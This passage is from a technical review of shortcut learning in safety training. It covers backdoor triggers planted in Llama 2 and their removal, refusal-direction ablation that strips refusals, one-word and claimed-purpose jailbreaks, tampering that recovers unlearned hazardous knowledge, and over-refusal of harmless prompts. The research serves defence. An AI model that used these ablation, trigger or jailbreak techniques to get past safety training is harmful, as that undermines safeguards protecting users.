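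Casper and colleagues' earlier untargeted experiments gave less consistent results. The researchers planted eight triggers in an ImageNet classifier, then trained it further on clean images. Four triggers were coloured patches or similar insertions, and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on clean and triggered images using the area under a curve of the best results. Latent attacks improved this area by 68% more than pixel attacks did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. Natural features resemble the backgrounds in Waterbirds much more closely than patches do.

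Casper and colleagues planted the same keyword triggers in Llama 2 7B in two experiments, then trained the model further on a different conversation dataset in each. On one dataset, training with latent attacks removed the triggers better than training with embedding attacks, but on the other it did worse. At some settings, both methods entrenched a trigger further, as did training with random changes to the activations.

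#### Why removal can work without the trigger

Different triggers may act through similar internal changes. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the average change in a model's activations when a trigger that makes it answer harmful requests is added to the prompt. For two triggers of the same type, such as two words, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For a word and a writing style, or a word and a sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers caution that some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar responses.

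They turned this finding into a defence by planting a trigger of their own and training the model to ignore it, which also weakened the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of transfer in three model families. Neither method uses latent attacks, but both support the idea that a trainer can block a route from many triggers to one bad response without finding each trigger.

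Blocking the route to the unwanted response may repair a backdoored model, because once the trigger loses its influence, the response can again depend on whether the prompt is harmful. Over-refusal is harder to fix. The model wrongly refuses harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, but it still needs to refuse harmful prompts. Blocking the route to refusal would make the model unsafe, so training has to change which prompts lead to refusal.

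### Unlearning and relearning

Relearning tests check whether training has removed information or only made it harder to elicit. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to make Zephyr-7B forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. One raises the loss on documents about these subjects, and the other scrambles the activations those documents produce. The researchers added latent attacks that made the unwanted text more likely, then trained the model to forget the knowledge despite the attacks.

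To test the result, they retrained each model on the same two documents for up to 20 steps. The table gives accuracy afterwards on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Forgetting method | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Raised loss | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Raised loss, latent attacks | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Scrambled activations | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| Scrambled activations, latent attacks | 43.0% | 31.0% |

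The original model scored 62.5% and 43.2%. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without latent attacks, and 59.9% with them. Two documents can't contain the answers to all those questions, so much of the knowledge must have survived the training in some form.

A later test found no such advantage. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover the biology knowledge by changing the models' activations or weights. Without latent attacks in training, the activation-scrambling method lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, and the strongest tampering test raised it back to 57%. With latent attacks, accuracy fell to 32% and recovered to 64%. The recovery was about the same size in both cases, but the model trained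 with latent attacks ended closer to its original accuracy. The paper compared one selected checkpoint per method, so other settings could still work better.

These experiments show that a model can stop giving a response while keeping most of what it needs to produce that response. This is relevant to shortcut repair, even though the experiments concern information that the trainers want to remove, while shortcut repair tries to give a neglected feature more weight.

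### How the representation of refusal changes

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one trained with embedding attacks and one trained with untargeted attacks on the fourth hidden layer. They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each model and recorded the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to measure how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

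They also computed each model's refusal direction, r̂, by averaging the differences at the last token in layer 14 and scaling the result to length one. They removed it from every activation vector h while the model ran:

$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$$

The last column of the table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Training | Variation on first direction | Variation on first two | Refusals after removal |
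|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49.4% | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Latent attacks | 54% | 74% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues expected latent attacks to spread refusal over more directions, but refusal became more concentrated. Removing the model's own refusal direction left it with the fewest refusals. They conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the released model, but the difference is only 3.5 points and the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of embedding attacks is much clearer.

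The latently trained model held up better against a direction computed from the released model. Its own direction did the most damage of the three when applied to the other models. The researchers describe its representation of refusal as more precise, which protects it against attacks built on another model but allows a stronger attack by anyone who can read its activations.

A more precise representation of refusal is not necessarily a better representation of harm. If the last token Abbas and colleagues used was part of the chat template, they probably measured whether the model would refuse, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position encode refusal. Abbas and colleagues also took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style. They studied only one model and are unsure what the directions mean.

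#### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu and colleagues built this removal into training. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), replaces the inner search with a fixed change. It subtracts the average difference r between harmful and harmless prompts from the activations of harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$-p\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\,h-r)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\,h)$$

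Here p is the share of training steps that include the subtraction. The difference shifts as the model learns, so the researchers recompute it every four steps from 32 prompts of each kind. Recomputing it adds about half a forward pass to each step, while a full inner search adds ten forward and ten backward passes.

Among the variants, ReFAT comes closest to training with the dominant feature missing. With the refusal direction removed from Llama 3 8B at test time, 53.3% of the released model's responses to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 45.0% for Sheshadri and colleagues' model and 10.4% for the model trained with ReFAT. The ReFAT model must have learned to use other information to decide when to refuse.

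That information may include other surface cues. The average difference between the two sets of prompts combines harmfulness with everything else that distinguishes them, including alarming words, so removing it can't force a model to use harmfulness in particular. Yu and colleagues found that some optimised prompts still worked, often by getting the model to switch to another language or to slang. With ReFAT, the refusal rate on XSTest was only 2.4%, but the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. Yi and colleagues measured 29.2% over-refusal for the same method on OR-Bench.

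### A recovered feature or a response that is harder to elicit

If training gives more weight to harmfulness, a model that relied on an alarming word should answer fewer harmful requests without the word and refuse fewer harmless ones that contain it. If training only makes refusal more likely, the model will refuse more of both. The following invented refusal rates show the difference:

| | Harmful, no alarming word | Harmless, alarming word |
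|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| Model refuses more readily | 90% | 80% |
| Harmfulness gains weight | 90% | 10% |

In the second row, the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1−p)), rise by 1.8 for both kinds of prompt, so the model is no better at telling them apart than before. Because jailbreak tests correspond roughly to the first column, they can't distinguish the second row from the third.

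Yi and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this comparison for targeted latent training. The log-odds of refusing an alarming but harmless prompt rose by 2.0, and those of withstanding PAIR on HarmBench rose by 2.6. A general shift towards refusal could therefore account for about three quarters of the gain. The two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness, so this is only an indication, but the result doesn't look like the third row. The backdoor results are better evidence of repair, because the trigger lost most of its influence while responses without it stayed about as safe as under DPO alone.

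Researchers could plant a cue to test directly whether targeted latent attacks improve a model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They could start from a base model without safety training and put a harmless word into 90% of the prompts it learns to refuse and 10% of those it learns to answer. They would then continue training separate copies of this model with plain refusal training, with random changes to the activations, or with targeted latent attacks. Finally, they would compare the copies' refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the word. The random changes serve as a control because any disturbance might weaken a recently learned cue.

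The researchers could also steer each model along the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of the instruction. If refusals had come to depend more on harmfulness, the same amount of steering should change them more than before, and the planted word should change them less.

Sheshadri and colleagues attack only harmful prompts, but a two-sided version of the method would be worth including. It would also attack harmless prompts that contain alarming words, searching for changes that produce a refusal and training the model to answer despite them. A uniform shift towards refusal would then raise the loss on the harmless half of the attacked prompts. Unlike the original, this version requires the developer to suspect particular words, or at least to collect harmless prompts that look alarming.

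Latent adversarial training is easier to test on safety guards because they give only two verdicts. The inner step could search for changes that make a guard classify a harmful response as unharmful. This search requires no harmful responses that contain refusals, so it would work with WildGuardMix. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient form of latent training and tests it on classifiers built from language models, leaving open-ended text for later work. Inserting refusal phrases, as Feng and colleagues did, would show whether a guard trained this way had become less sensitive to the cue. Researchers would also have to check whether the guard wrongly flagged more genuine refusals as harmful.

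None of the experiments by Casper, Sheshadri, Yu, Yi or Abbas and their colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments. Waterbirds would be a good place to start, because the standard pretrained network already recognises most of the birds, but the background has more influence on its predictions. The two-feature calculation suggests that latent attacks should narrow the gap between groups without closing it. Researchers would need to use a small set of examples with group labels to choose which layer to attack and how large the attack can be. They would also need to compare the result with random changes of the same size and with training a new last layer on the original network.

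## Fine-tuning methods built to remove cues from safety training

Several recent methods target cues found in safety data. They add harmless prompts with the same wording as harmful ones, hide the chat template during training, rewrite the refusals, make the model unlearn harmful answers, or remove part of the weight change after training. The first four have reduced over-refusal in safety-tuned models but usually made them somewhat less safe. Researchers have so far tested the fifth only on ordinary text classification.

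### How harmless wording becomes a cue

A harmful prompt consists mostly of harmless words. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from prompts in a safety dataset. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to open the cabinet and fetch the documents legally. The researchers then took a Llama 3 model that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up prompts rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. On loose paraphrases that left out some of the original details, it rose from 2.0% to 45.4%.

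The 26-point gap suggests that the model's refusals depended partly on particular wording. But it still refused nearly half of the loose paraphrases, so exact wording can't explain all of the over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *DeShortcut-Align*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each of 150 harmful prompts, they generated a harmless one that kept the alarming words. The trained model withstood 98.67% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. It still solved 91.8% of the problems in a maths benchmark, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, the test included no harmless prompts on the same subjects without the alarming words, so the model may have been reacting to subjects such as hacking as well as to the words.

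### Adding harmless prompts that contain the cue

The most direct remedy is to train on contrastive data, the researchers' term for harmless prompts that contain the cue. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which also proposes a contrastive method against over-refusal, gives the example "How to kill a python process". If the training data include an answer to that question, a model that refuses every prompt containing "kill" gets a high loss.

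Xue and colleagues generated 248 harmless training examples from their cleaned-up prompts and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

| Harmless training data | Llama 3: harmless refused / harmful answered | Qwen2.5: harmless refused / harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
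| No safety training | 6.5% / 83.4% | 3.9% / 85.5% |
| Alpaca, about 22,000 examples | 89.6% / 0.5% | 67.5% / 0.3% |
| Matched prompts, 248 examples | 28.5% / 4.4% | 28.5% / 3.2% |

The matched prompts reduced over-refusal far more than a dataset about 90 times as large did, but they also slightly reduced safety. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below their level before safety training, but the average refusal rates remain well above that level.

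Alarming words can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model refused 96% of school arithmetic problems after training with Alpaca, compared with 1% after training with the matched prompts. The model trained with Alpaca may have learned to answer only prompts that looked like Alpaca's. The matched prompts come from the same source as the harmful ones, so a model can't tell them apart by general style. Contrastive data can therefore remove cues that nobody listed, if both kinds of prompt share them.

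### Choosing which words to keep

*DeShortcut-Align* selects the words by masking. Liu and colleagues take a harmful prompt that the model refuses, replace one token at a time with a neutral mask, and measure how much the probability of the same refusal changes:

$$s(x_i)=\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde X^{(i)},y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\Big]\right|$$

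X is the original prompt, X̃^(i) is the prompt with token i masked, and A is the set of tokens in the final answer. If masking "exploit" lowers the average log-probability of the refusal from −0.2 to −0.9, that token scores 0.7. The researchers average the scores over three versions of the prompt, each with a different amount of surrounding template text. They keep the 15 highest-scoring tokens, or half of the prompt's tokens if that is fewer.

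GPT-4o then writes a harmless prompt that contains those tokens, such as a question about defending a system instead of attacking it, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. For supervised fine-tuning, this added 627 harmless prompts to 1,000 harmful ones. A human expert checked generated prompts and judged 98.67% of those checked to be harmless.

A high score doesn't prove that a token is a shortcut, because masking a word such as "steal" may also remove the evidence of harmful intent. The score is computed with the model's written reasoning held fixed. If the model has already concluded in that reasoning that the request is harmful, masking a word in the prompt may hardly change the refusal, even if the word led the model to that conclusion. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their score is the definitive way to find shortcuts.

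They compared it with three other ways of choosing tokens on the 7B model. Defence is the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't comply with, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Tokens kept in the harmless prompts | Defence | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompts | 90.20% | 48.67% |
| Random | 80.22% | 35.33% |
| Chosen by gradient | 80.13% | 34.33% |
| Chosen by attention | 85.31% | 32.67% |
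| Chosen by masking score | 85.86% | 28.00% |

Choosing tokens at random instead of by the masking score achieved about two thirds of the reduction in over-refusal, so most of the benefit comes from adding related harmless prompts. The alarming words may still matter, because a random selection that can cover half of a prompt will include many of them. The score's clearer advantage over random selection is that the model keeps more of its defence.

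### Hiding the chat template

The second part of *DeShortcut-Align* addresses dependence on the template. During fine-tuning, the model processes each harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with an attention mask that stops it from reading the template tokens. It has to produce the same refusal both times:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid X)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid X_{\text{hidden}})$$

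The weight α is 0.5, and the second term starts in the third of five passes over the data. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates a response with the template visible. If a judge scores the response as safe, a similar term makes that response more likely with the template hidden. Liu and colleagues limit the size of this term relative to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

In supervised fine-tuning, the second term applies only to harmful prompts, so a model could satisfy it by refusing every request whenever the template is missing. The over-refusal results don't separate prompts with and without the template, so they can't rule this out.

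### What changed in the 7B model

Liu and colleagues define the template gap as the defence rate with the template minus the rate without it, averaged over three benchmarks. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model had a gap of 12.83 points and refused 48.67% of harmless but alarming prompts. With the full method, the gap was 3.57 points and the model refused 33.67% of those prompts.

The smaller gap sounds like better safety without the template, but only one benchmark shows that:

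| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning: with / without template | Full method: with / without template |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 84.8% / 77.6% | 76.0% / 76.8% |
| StrongReject | 99.0% / 77.7% | 99.4% / 96.5% |
| WildChat | 86.8% / 76.8% | 83.0% / 74.3% |

On StrongReject, the defence rate without the template rose by almost 19 points. On WildJailbreak, the gap between the rates with and without the template closed because the rate with the template fell to match the other. On WildChat, both rates fell. Interpreting the gap requires both rates, because it can shrink when the model gets worse in the normal setting, with the template.

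Supervised fine-tuning with the full method also lowered WildJailbreak defence in the 14B model (from 92.0% to 80.0%) and the 4B model (from 94.0% to 80.4%). With GRPO, the losses were smaller, and over-refusal in the 7B model fell from 74.33% to 31.00%. The gains don't seem to be due to chance in a single training run, since across three supervised runs of a 1.7B model, the average template gap fell from 23.80 to 11.92 points and average over-refusal fell from 34.11% to 27.89%.

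The researchers also trained the 7B model with each part of the method alone:

| Training | Supervised: template gap / over-refusal | GRPO: template gap / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.83 / 48.67% | 6.54 / 74.33% |
| Harmless prompts only | 14.35 / 28.00% | 12.94 / 28.67% |
| Template hiding only | 4.82 / 48.00% | 2.64 / 70.00% |
| Both | 3.57 / 33.67% | 3.63 / 31.00% |

Each part mainly reduces the model's reliance on the cue it targets. Under GRPO, using the harmless prompts alone nearly doubled the template gap, perhaps because a model that can no longer rely on words relies more on the template. A developer who removes one cue should therefore measure the others again.

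The harmless prompts also caused the WildJailbreak loss. Defence was 76.0% with those prompts alone and 85.6% with template hiding alone. Many of the prompts give a legitimate purpose, such as study or a security audit. Jailbreaks often claim such purposes too, so the model may have learned to trust these claims. This explanation is uncertain because the model's defence against PAIR's rewritten requests rose from 70% to 86%.

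### Do flat rewards show gradient starvation?

Liu and colleagues describe three stages in ordinary GRPO training. In the first 40 steps, the reward and the template gap rise quickly. From step 40 to 100, the template gap narrows while over-refusal keeps rising. After step 100, the reward levels off near its maximum and the policy-gradient loss becomes very small. They interpret this last stage as gradient starvation, in which the cues have used up the signal that the model needed to learn intent.

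The loss curve alone doesn't support this reading. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards provides no training signal, regardless of why the responses were rewarded. Liu and colleagues prove this to justify leaving out prompts that the model always or never handles correctly. A model that judged intent perfectly would also get full reward and stop receiving a signal.

The size of the loss is also a poor measure of the training signal. In the paper's formula, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the policy part of the loss is zero at the first update on each batch even when its gradient is large. The rise in over-refusal is better evidence that the model relied on cues, because it measures behaviour. To show starvation, researchers would have to measure how much the model's use of harmfulness changes during training, for example by steering the model along a harmfulness direction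 at several checkpoints. They would also have to compare the result with training where the cue doesn't predict refusal.

The paper also offers a simplified linear model in which a cue that hardly varies is easier to learn than intent, which varies a lot. If every response is nearly the same refusal, the cue can reduce the loss to almost zero before the model learns intent. This explanation fits the chat template, which is the same in every prompt, better than it fits alarming words, since a word can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones only if some prompts lack it. Liu and colleagues present the linear model as a heuristic, not a general theorem.

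### Rewriting the refusals

If nearly identical refusals make cues easy to learn, more varied responses might help without any new prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by splitting each refusal in the training data into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the safety responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

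| Response to harmful training prompts | Harmless prompts answered: XSTest / OKTest | Harmful prompts answered: AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% / 54% | 2% / 4% |
| Statement only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

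Without the statement, the model answered 71% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39% with it. Harmful answers stayed rare, although they rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was about the same with the statement (21%) and without it (20%).

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models rely on surface cues. The gain from moving the statement to the end suggests a more specific cause. When every refusal opens with the same words, an alarming word in the prompt only has to make those words likely for the rest of the refusal to follow. Training on a rationale that names the requested action encourages the model to process the request before predicting the response. Both explanations fit the results. Testing the same models on prompts that differ only in one alarming word would show whether they rely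 on such words less.

### Opening words in vision-language models

Some cues in safety training data have nothing to do with danger. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counted the first words of the questions in safety data for models that answer questions about images. In VLGuard, a common training set, over 80% of the harmless questions begin with "what", while "share" appears only in harmful ones. The paper uses "non-rejection bias" for the link between a word such as "what" and an answer, and "rejection bias" for the link between a word such as "share" and a refusal.

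The one-word test rewrites a harmful question to start with "What", or a harmless one to start with "Share". The table gives results for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard. An attack counts as successful if any of three "What" versions of a question gets a harmful answer. The "Share" test uses one version.

| Training | Harmful answers: original / "What" | Harmless questions refused: original / "Share" |
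|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% / 90.27% | 0.36% / 0.36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, safety data mixed in | 0.23% / 54.98% | 4.48% / 91.76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, safety data afterwards | 0.23% / 46.83% | 2.69% / 90.83% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.49% / 12.92% | 2.51% / 11.69% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.29% / 10.18% | 1.25% / 7.56% |

Three attempts make any attack more likely to succeed, which may explain some of the rise in the model without safety training. With a single attempt, the rate of harmful answers from the first fine-tuned model still rose from 0.23% to 24.66%. Paraphrases that didn't begin with "What" still didn't work. The effect of "Share" is even clearer, because it had no effect on the model without safety training.

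A second dataset, SPA-VL, gives further evidence that the training data determine how a word affects refusals. In a model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning, starting a harmless question with "What" raised refusals from 39% to 79%, whereas the same word made the VLGuard models answer harmful questions.

### Unlearning harmful answers

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning because it doesn't train the model to give a stock refusal to harmful questions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of unwanted text relative to a frozen copy of the model, much like DPO without a preferred response. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations of harmful examples towards a random vector v:

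$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert_2^2$$

Here M is the model's activations at a chosen layer, D_u is the set of harmful examples, and c sets the size of the target. Other loss terms preserve performance on ordinary questions.

These methods greatly reduced the effect of both opening words, but the model rarely refused after RMU training. On the original harmful questions, 93.96% of its responses were irrelevant and only 4.75% were refusals. With NPO, 46.42% were irrelevant and 51.09% were refusals. An irrelevant answer is safe but doesn't tell the user that the model has declined to help.

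This also makes the over-refusal results hard to interpret. The test counts refusals of harmless questions, so an irrelevant answer to a harmless "Share" question would not appear in the last column of the table. Accuracy on ordinary image questions fell by only about one or two points, but those benchmarks don't include questions rewritten to begin with "Share". Counting useful answers to those questions would show whether unlearning had removed the cue or only changed the model's response to it.

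Unlearning still requires the trainer to decide which questions are harmful, although Chen and colleagues describe it as label-free because it doesn't use refusals as training targets. The harmful and harmless questions also still differ in their opening words, and nothing in the loss prevents a model from learning to scramble its activations whenever a question starts with "Share". The results suggest that this happens much less than with supervised fine-tuning.

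### Removing the weaker part of the update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, repair a model after ordinary fine-tuning, without more training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply singular value decomposition to the difference:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term responds to one input direction, v_i, with a strength set by its singular value, σ_i. The researchers keep only the terms with the largest singular values and add them back to the base weights.

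The paper tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, a dataset in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For each combination of model and dataset, it reported the largest reduction in the bias gap that lowered accuracy by less than two points. The gap is accuracy on the groups where the cue helps minus accuracy on those where it misleads. It fell by between 23% and 68%, with 5% to 20% of the terms kept. The largest reduction was for the 0.5B model on CivilComments, where the gap fell to roughly 30% of the original while accuracy stayed at about 81%. The abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, which would be 80%, more than any of these results.

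Compressing the update doesn't require group labels, but using the size of the gap to choose how many terms to keep does. The reported reductions are also the best from each set of trials.

Sun and Troitskii propose that the model's task knowledge lies mainly in the stronger directions and its shortcut behaviour in the weaker ones. Keeping only the weakest directions or a random selection worked worse than keeping the strongest. LoRA, which restricts the update to a few directions from the start of training, did not reproduce the effect.

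Dropping terms also moves the weights back towards the base model, which may be less biased. The removed part isn't small, because capturing 90% of the update's total squared size takes 73% to 78% of the terms. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each gain could come from removing the shortcut, returning towards the base model, or both. Uniformly scaling the whole update down to the same size would help separate these explanations.

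### Can a dominant shortcut sit in the weaker directions?

The result does not necessarily contradict gradient starvation theory, in which a strong feature prevents a model from learning a weaker one. The theory's singular values measure how strongly features affect the outputs on the training examples, while Sun and Troitskii's singular values measure how much fine-tuning changed a weight matrix. A small weight change can have a large effect if the inputs have a large component in the direction it acts on, or if later layers amplify it. A pretrained model may already represent the cue, so fine-tuning needs only a small change to connect it to the label.

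Shortcuts also differ in how well they predict the label. In the four ordinary datasets, the model learns a good deal about the task as well as the cue. For an extreme case, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on a test set where the marker no longer predicted the label, with a gap of about 83 points. Keeping 5% of the terms raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to about 4 points. These results almost match the base model's, so the compression had mostly undone the fine-tuning.

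They attribute this to the marker being the only signal available to learn. That isn't quite right, because the reviews still expressed positive or negative opinions, and the base model could classify 88% of them correctly. Fine-tuning taught the model to follow the marker even though the intended feature was available, as gradient starvation theory would predict for a cue that fits every label. Increasing the marker's reliability from 60% to 100% would show whether shortcut behaviour moves from the weaker directions to the stronger ones.

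Sun and Troitskii leave safety fine-tuning for future work. They warn that the same operation might remove safety behaviour if that behaviour lies in the weaker directions. A test on a safety-tuned model would therefore need to measure harmful answers as well as over-refusal.

### Ideas shared with the older methods

| Newer method | Closest older method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that keep the cue | Just Train Twice and balanced last-layer retraining | Creates missing examples instead of repeating or reweighting existing ones |
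| Hiding the template | Latent adversarial training | Removes one known cue instead of searching for a harmful change |
| Varied rationales | Spectral decoupling | Makes the response harder to predict instead of penalising confidence |
| Unlearning | Latent adversarial training | Suppresses harmful answers without searching for an attack |
| Compressing the update | Last-layer reweighting | Repairs a finished model but changes weights throughout it |

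Contrastive data have the clearest advantage over the older methods when a group is missing from the training data, as in WildGuardMix, because reweighting can't supply the missing examples. Spectral decoupling and update compression are similar mostly in name, since spectral decoupling limits the logits during training and update compression removes weight changes afterwards.

None of these studies appears to have compared its method with any of the four older ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and three specialised safety methods as baselines. Chen and colleagues used two forms of supervised fine-tuning and a model trained on filtered data. Sun and Troitskii compared different selections of singular directions and LoRA. Label balancing is an obvious missing baseline on CivilComments, where it already does well.

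## Choosing an intervention and checking the result

The choice between these methods depends mostly on the training data. If the data is missing a group of examples, neither reweighting nor a confidence penalty can make up for it. After training, the developer has to test each group separately to see whether the method worked. Large comparisons show that some methods lose their advantage without group labels for choosing the final model, and that training a model not to rely on one cue can increase errors from another.

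### Choosing a first method

A developer can narrow the choice in five steps:

1. Name the cue. If nobody can, search the data for candidates. If the search fails, consider latent adversarial training, which needs examples of the bad behaviour but not of the cue.
2. Look for counterexamples in the training data. If there are none, write some before trying any form of reweighting.
3. Fit a probe for the intended feature and test it on counterexamples. If it succeeds, new weights on existing features may be enough. If it fails, train the whole network on more counterexamples.
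4. Check for a separate scoring head. Many safety guards and reward models have one, and refitting it is the cheapest repair. A chat model doesn't, so matched harmless and harmful prompts are a better starting point.
5. Compare the remaining options by cost, and include standard training with balanced labels as a baseline.

| Method | Requirements | Cost | Condition of the intended feature | Typical failure |
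|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | A fixed set of class scores, and some counterexamples | About the same as standard training | Underweighted or outvoted | Keeps a cue that predicts every label |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Counterexamples, clean labels and a small validation set with group labels | About three times standard training | Any, if there are enough varied counterexamples | Repeats wrong or rare labels |
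| Last-layer reweighting (DFR) | A scoring head, and held-out examples from every group | One pass over the held-out data and a small regression | Underweighted or outvoted | Can't supply an absent feature |
| Latent adversarial training | Access to activations, and examples of good and bad responses | Around ten extra forward and backward passes per step | Outvoted, especially by an unknown trigger | Refuses more harmless requests |

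For the first step, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find candidate cues in text. A language model reads small batches of unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns that are logically irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false expression that a program can run on any text, so a developer can count how often the pattern occurs with each label.

Automatic searches can miss subtle cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried to recover group labels by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. This worked when the cue was background brightness, but when the cue was gender, the clusters often reflected background colour and the researchers got no usable labels.

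### The cost of bad counterexamples

Counterexamples generated by a language model or image editor can have wrong labels. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) measured the effect of such errors on a version of Waterbirds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Randomly replacing the backgrounds in the training images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited images also had a bird of the other class pasted in, with the label unchanged, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. Training that randomised both cues tolerated more labelling mistakes. The study is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped with the theory, proofs and experiments, so the results need independent confirmation.

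The equivalent mistake in safety data is a rewritten prompt that is labeled "harmless" but is still harmful. If a check of 50 prompts finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 prompts without a mistake.

Alavi also shows why the probe in step 3 matters. One experiment added four artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs and trained a network from random weights. Retraining the whole network on images with the cues randomised gave 71.3% worst-group accuracy, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. On the bird images, where the network was pretrained, the two methods gave 98.2% and 95.7%. The cat-and-dog network apparently hadn't learned to tell the animals apart well enough for a new last layer to help.

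### An average that hides the failure

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a safety-tuned model on 1,000 requests. The cue is an alarming word, and a correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

| Group | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 450 | 98% |
| Harmless, without the cue | 450 | 97% |
| Harmful, without the cue | 50 | 60% |
| Harmless, with the cue | 50 | 55% |

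Average accuracy is

$$0.45(98)+0.45(97)+0.05(60)+0.05(55)=93.5\%$$

but worst-group accuracy is 55%. A model that looked only for the word would score 90% on this test. If the four groups were equally common among real users, the tested model's accuracy would fall to 77.5%.

Comparing averages can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model scores 93%, 92%, 85% and 80% on the four groups, in the same order. Its worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher than the first model's, but its average is lower, at 91.5%, so a developer who compared averages would keep the first model.

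Splitting the results by label doesn't reveal the failures on the small groups, because the large groups outnumber them nine to one within each label. The first model is right on 94.2% of harmful requests and 92.8% of harmless ones, compared with 92.2% and 90.8% for the second.

The small groups also make the estimates uncertain. An observed accuracy of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 69% with 50 requests, and about 51% to 59% with 500. A test set should therefore contain many more counterexamples than ordinary traffic would supply.

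### Rankings without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these methods in *Change is Hard*, training more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random settings for each method, then ran the best setting with three random seeds. They did not test spectral decoupling or latent adversarial training.

In the most realistic case tested, the developer has no group labels for training or tuning. Methods that normally balance groups instead balance classes, and the developer chooses settings by worst-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

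| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
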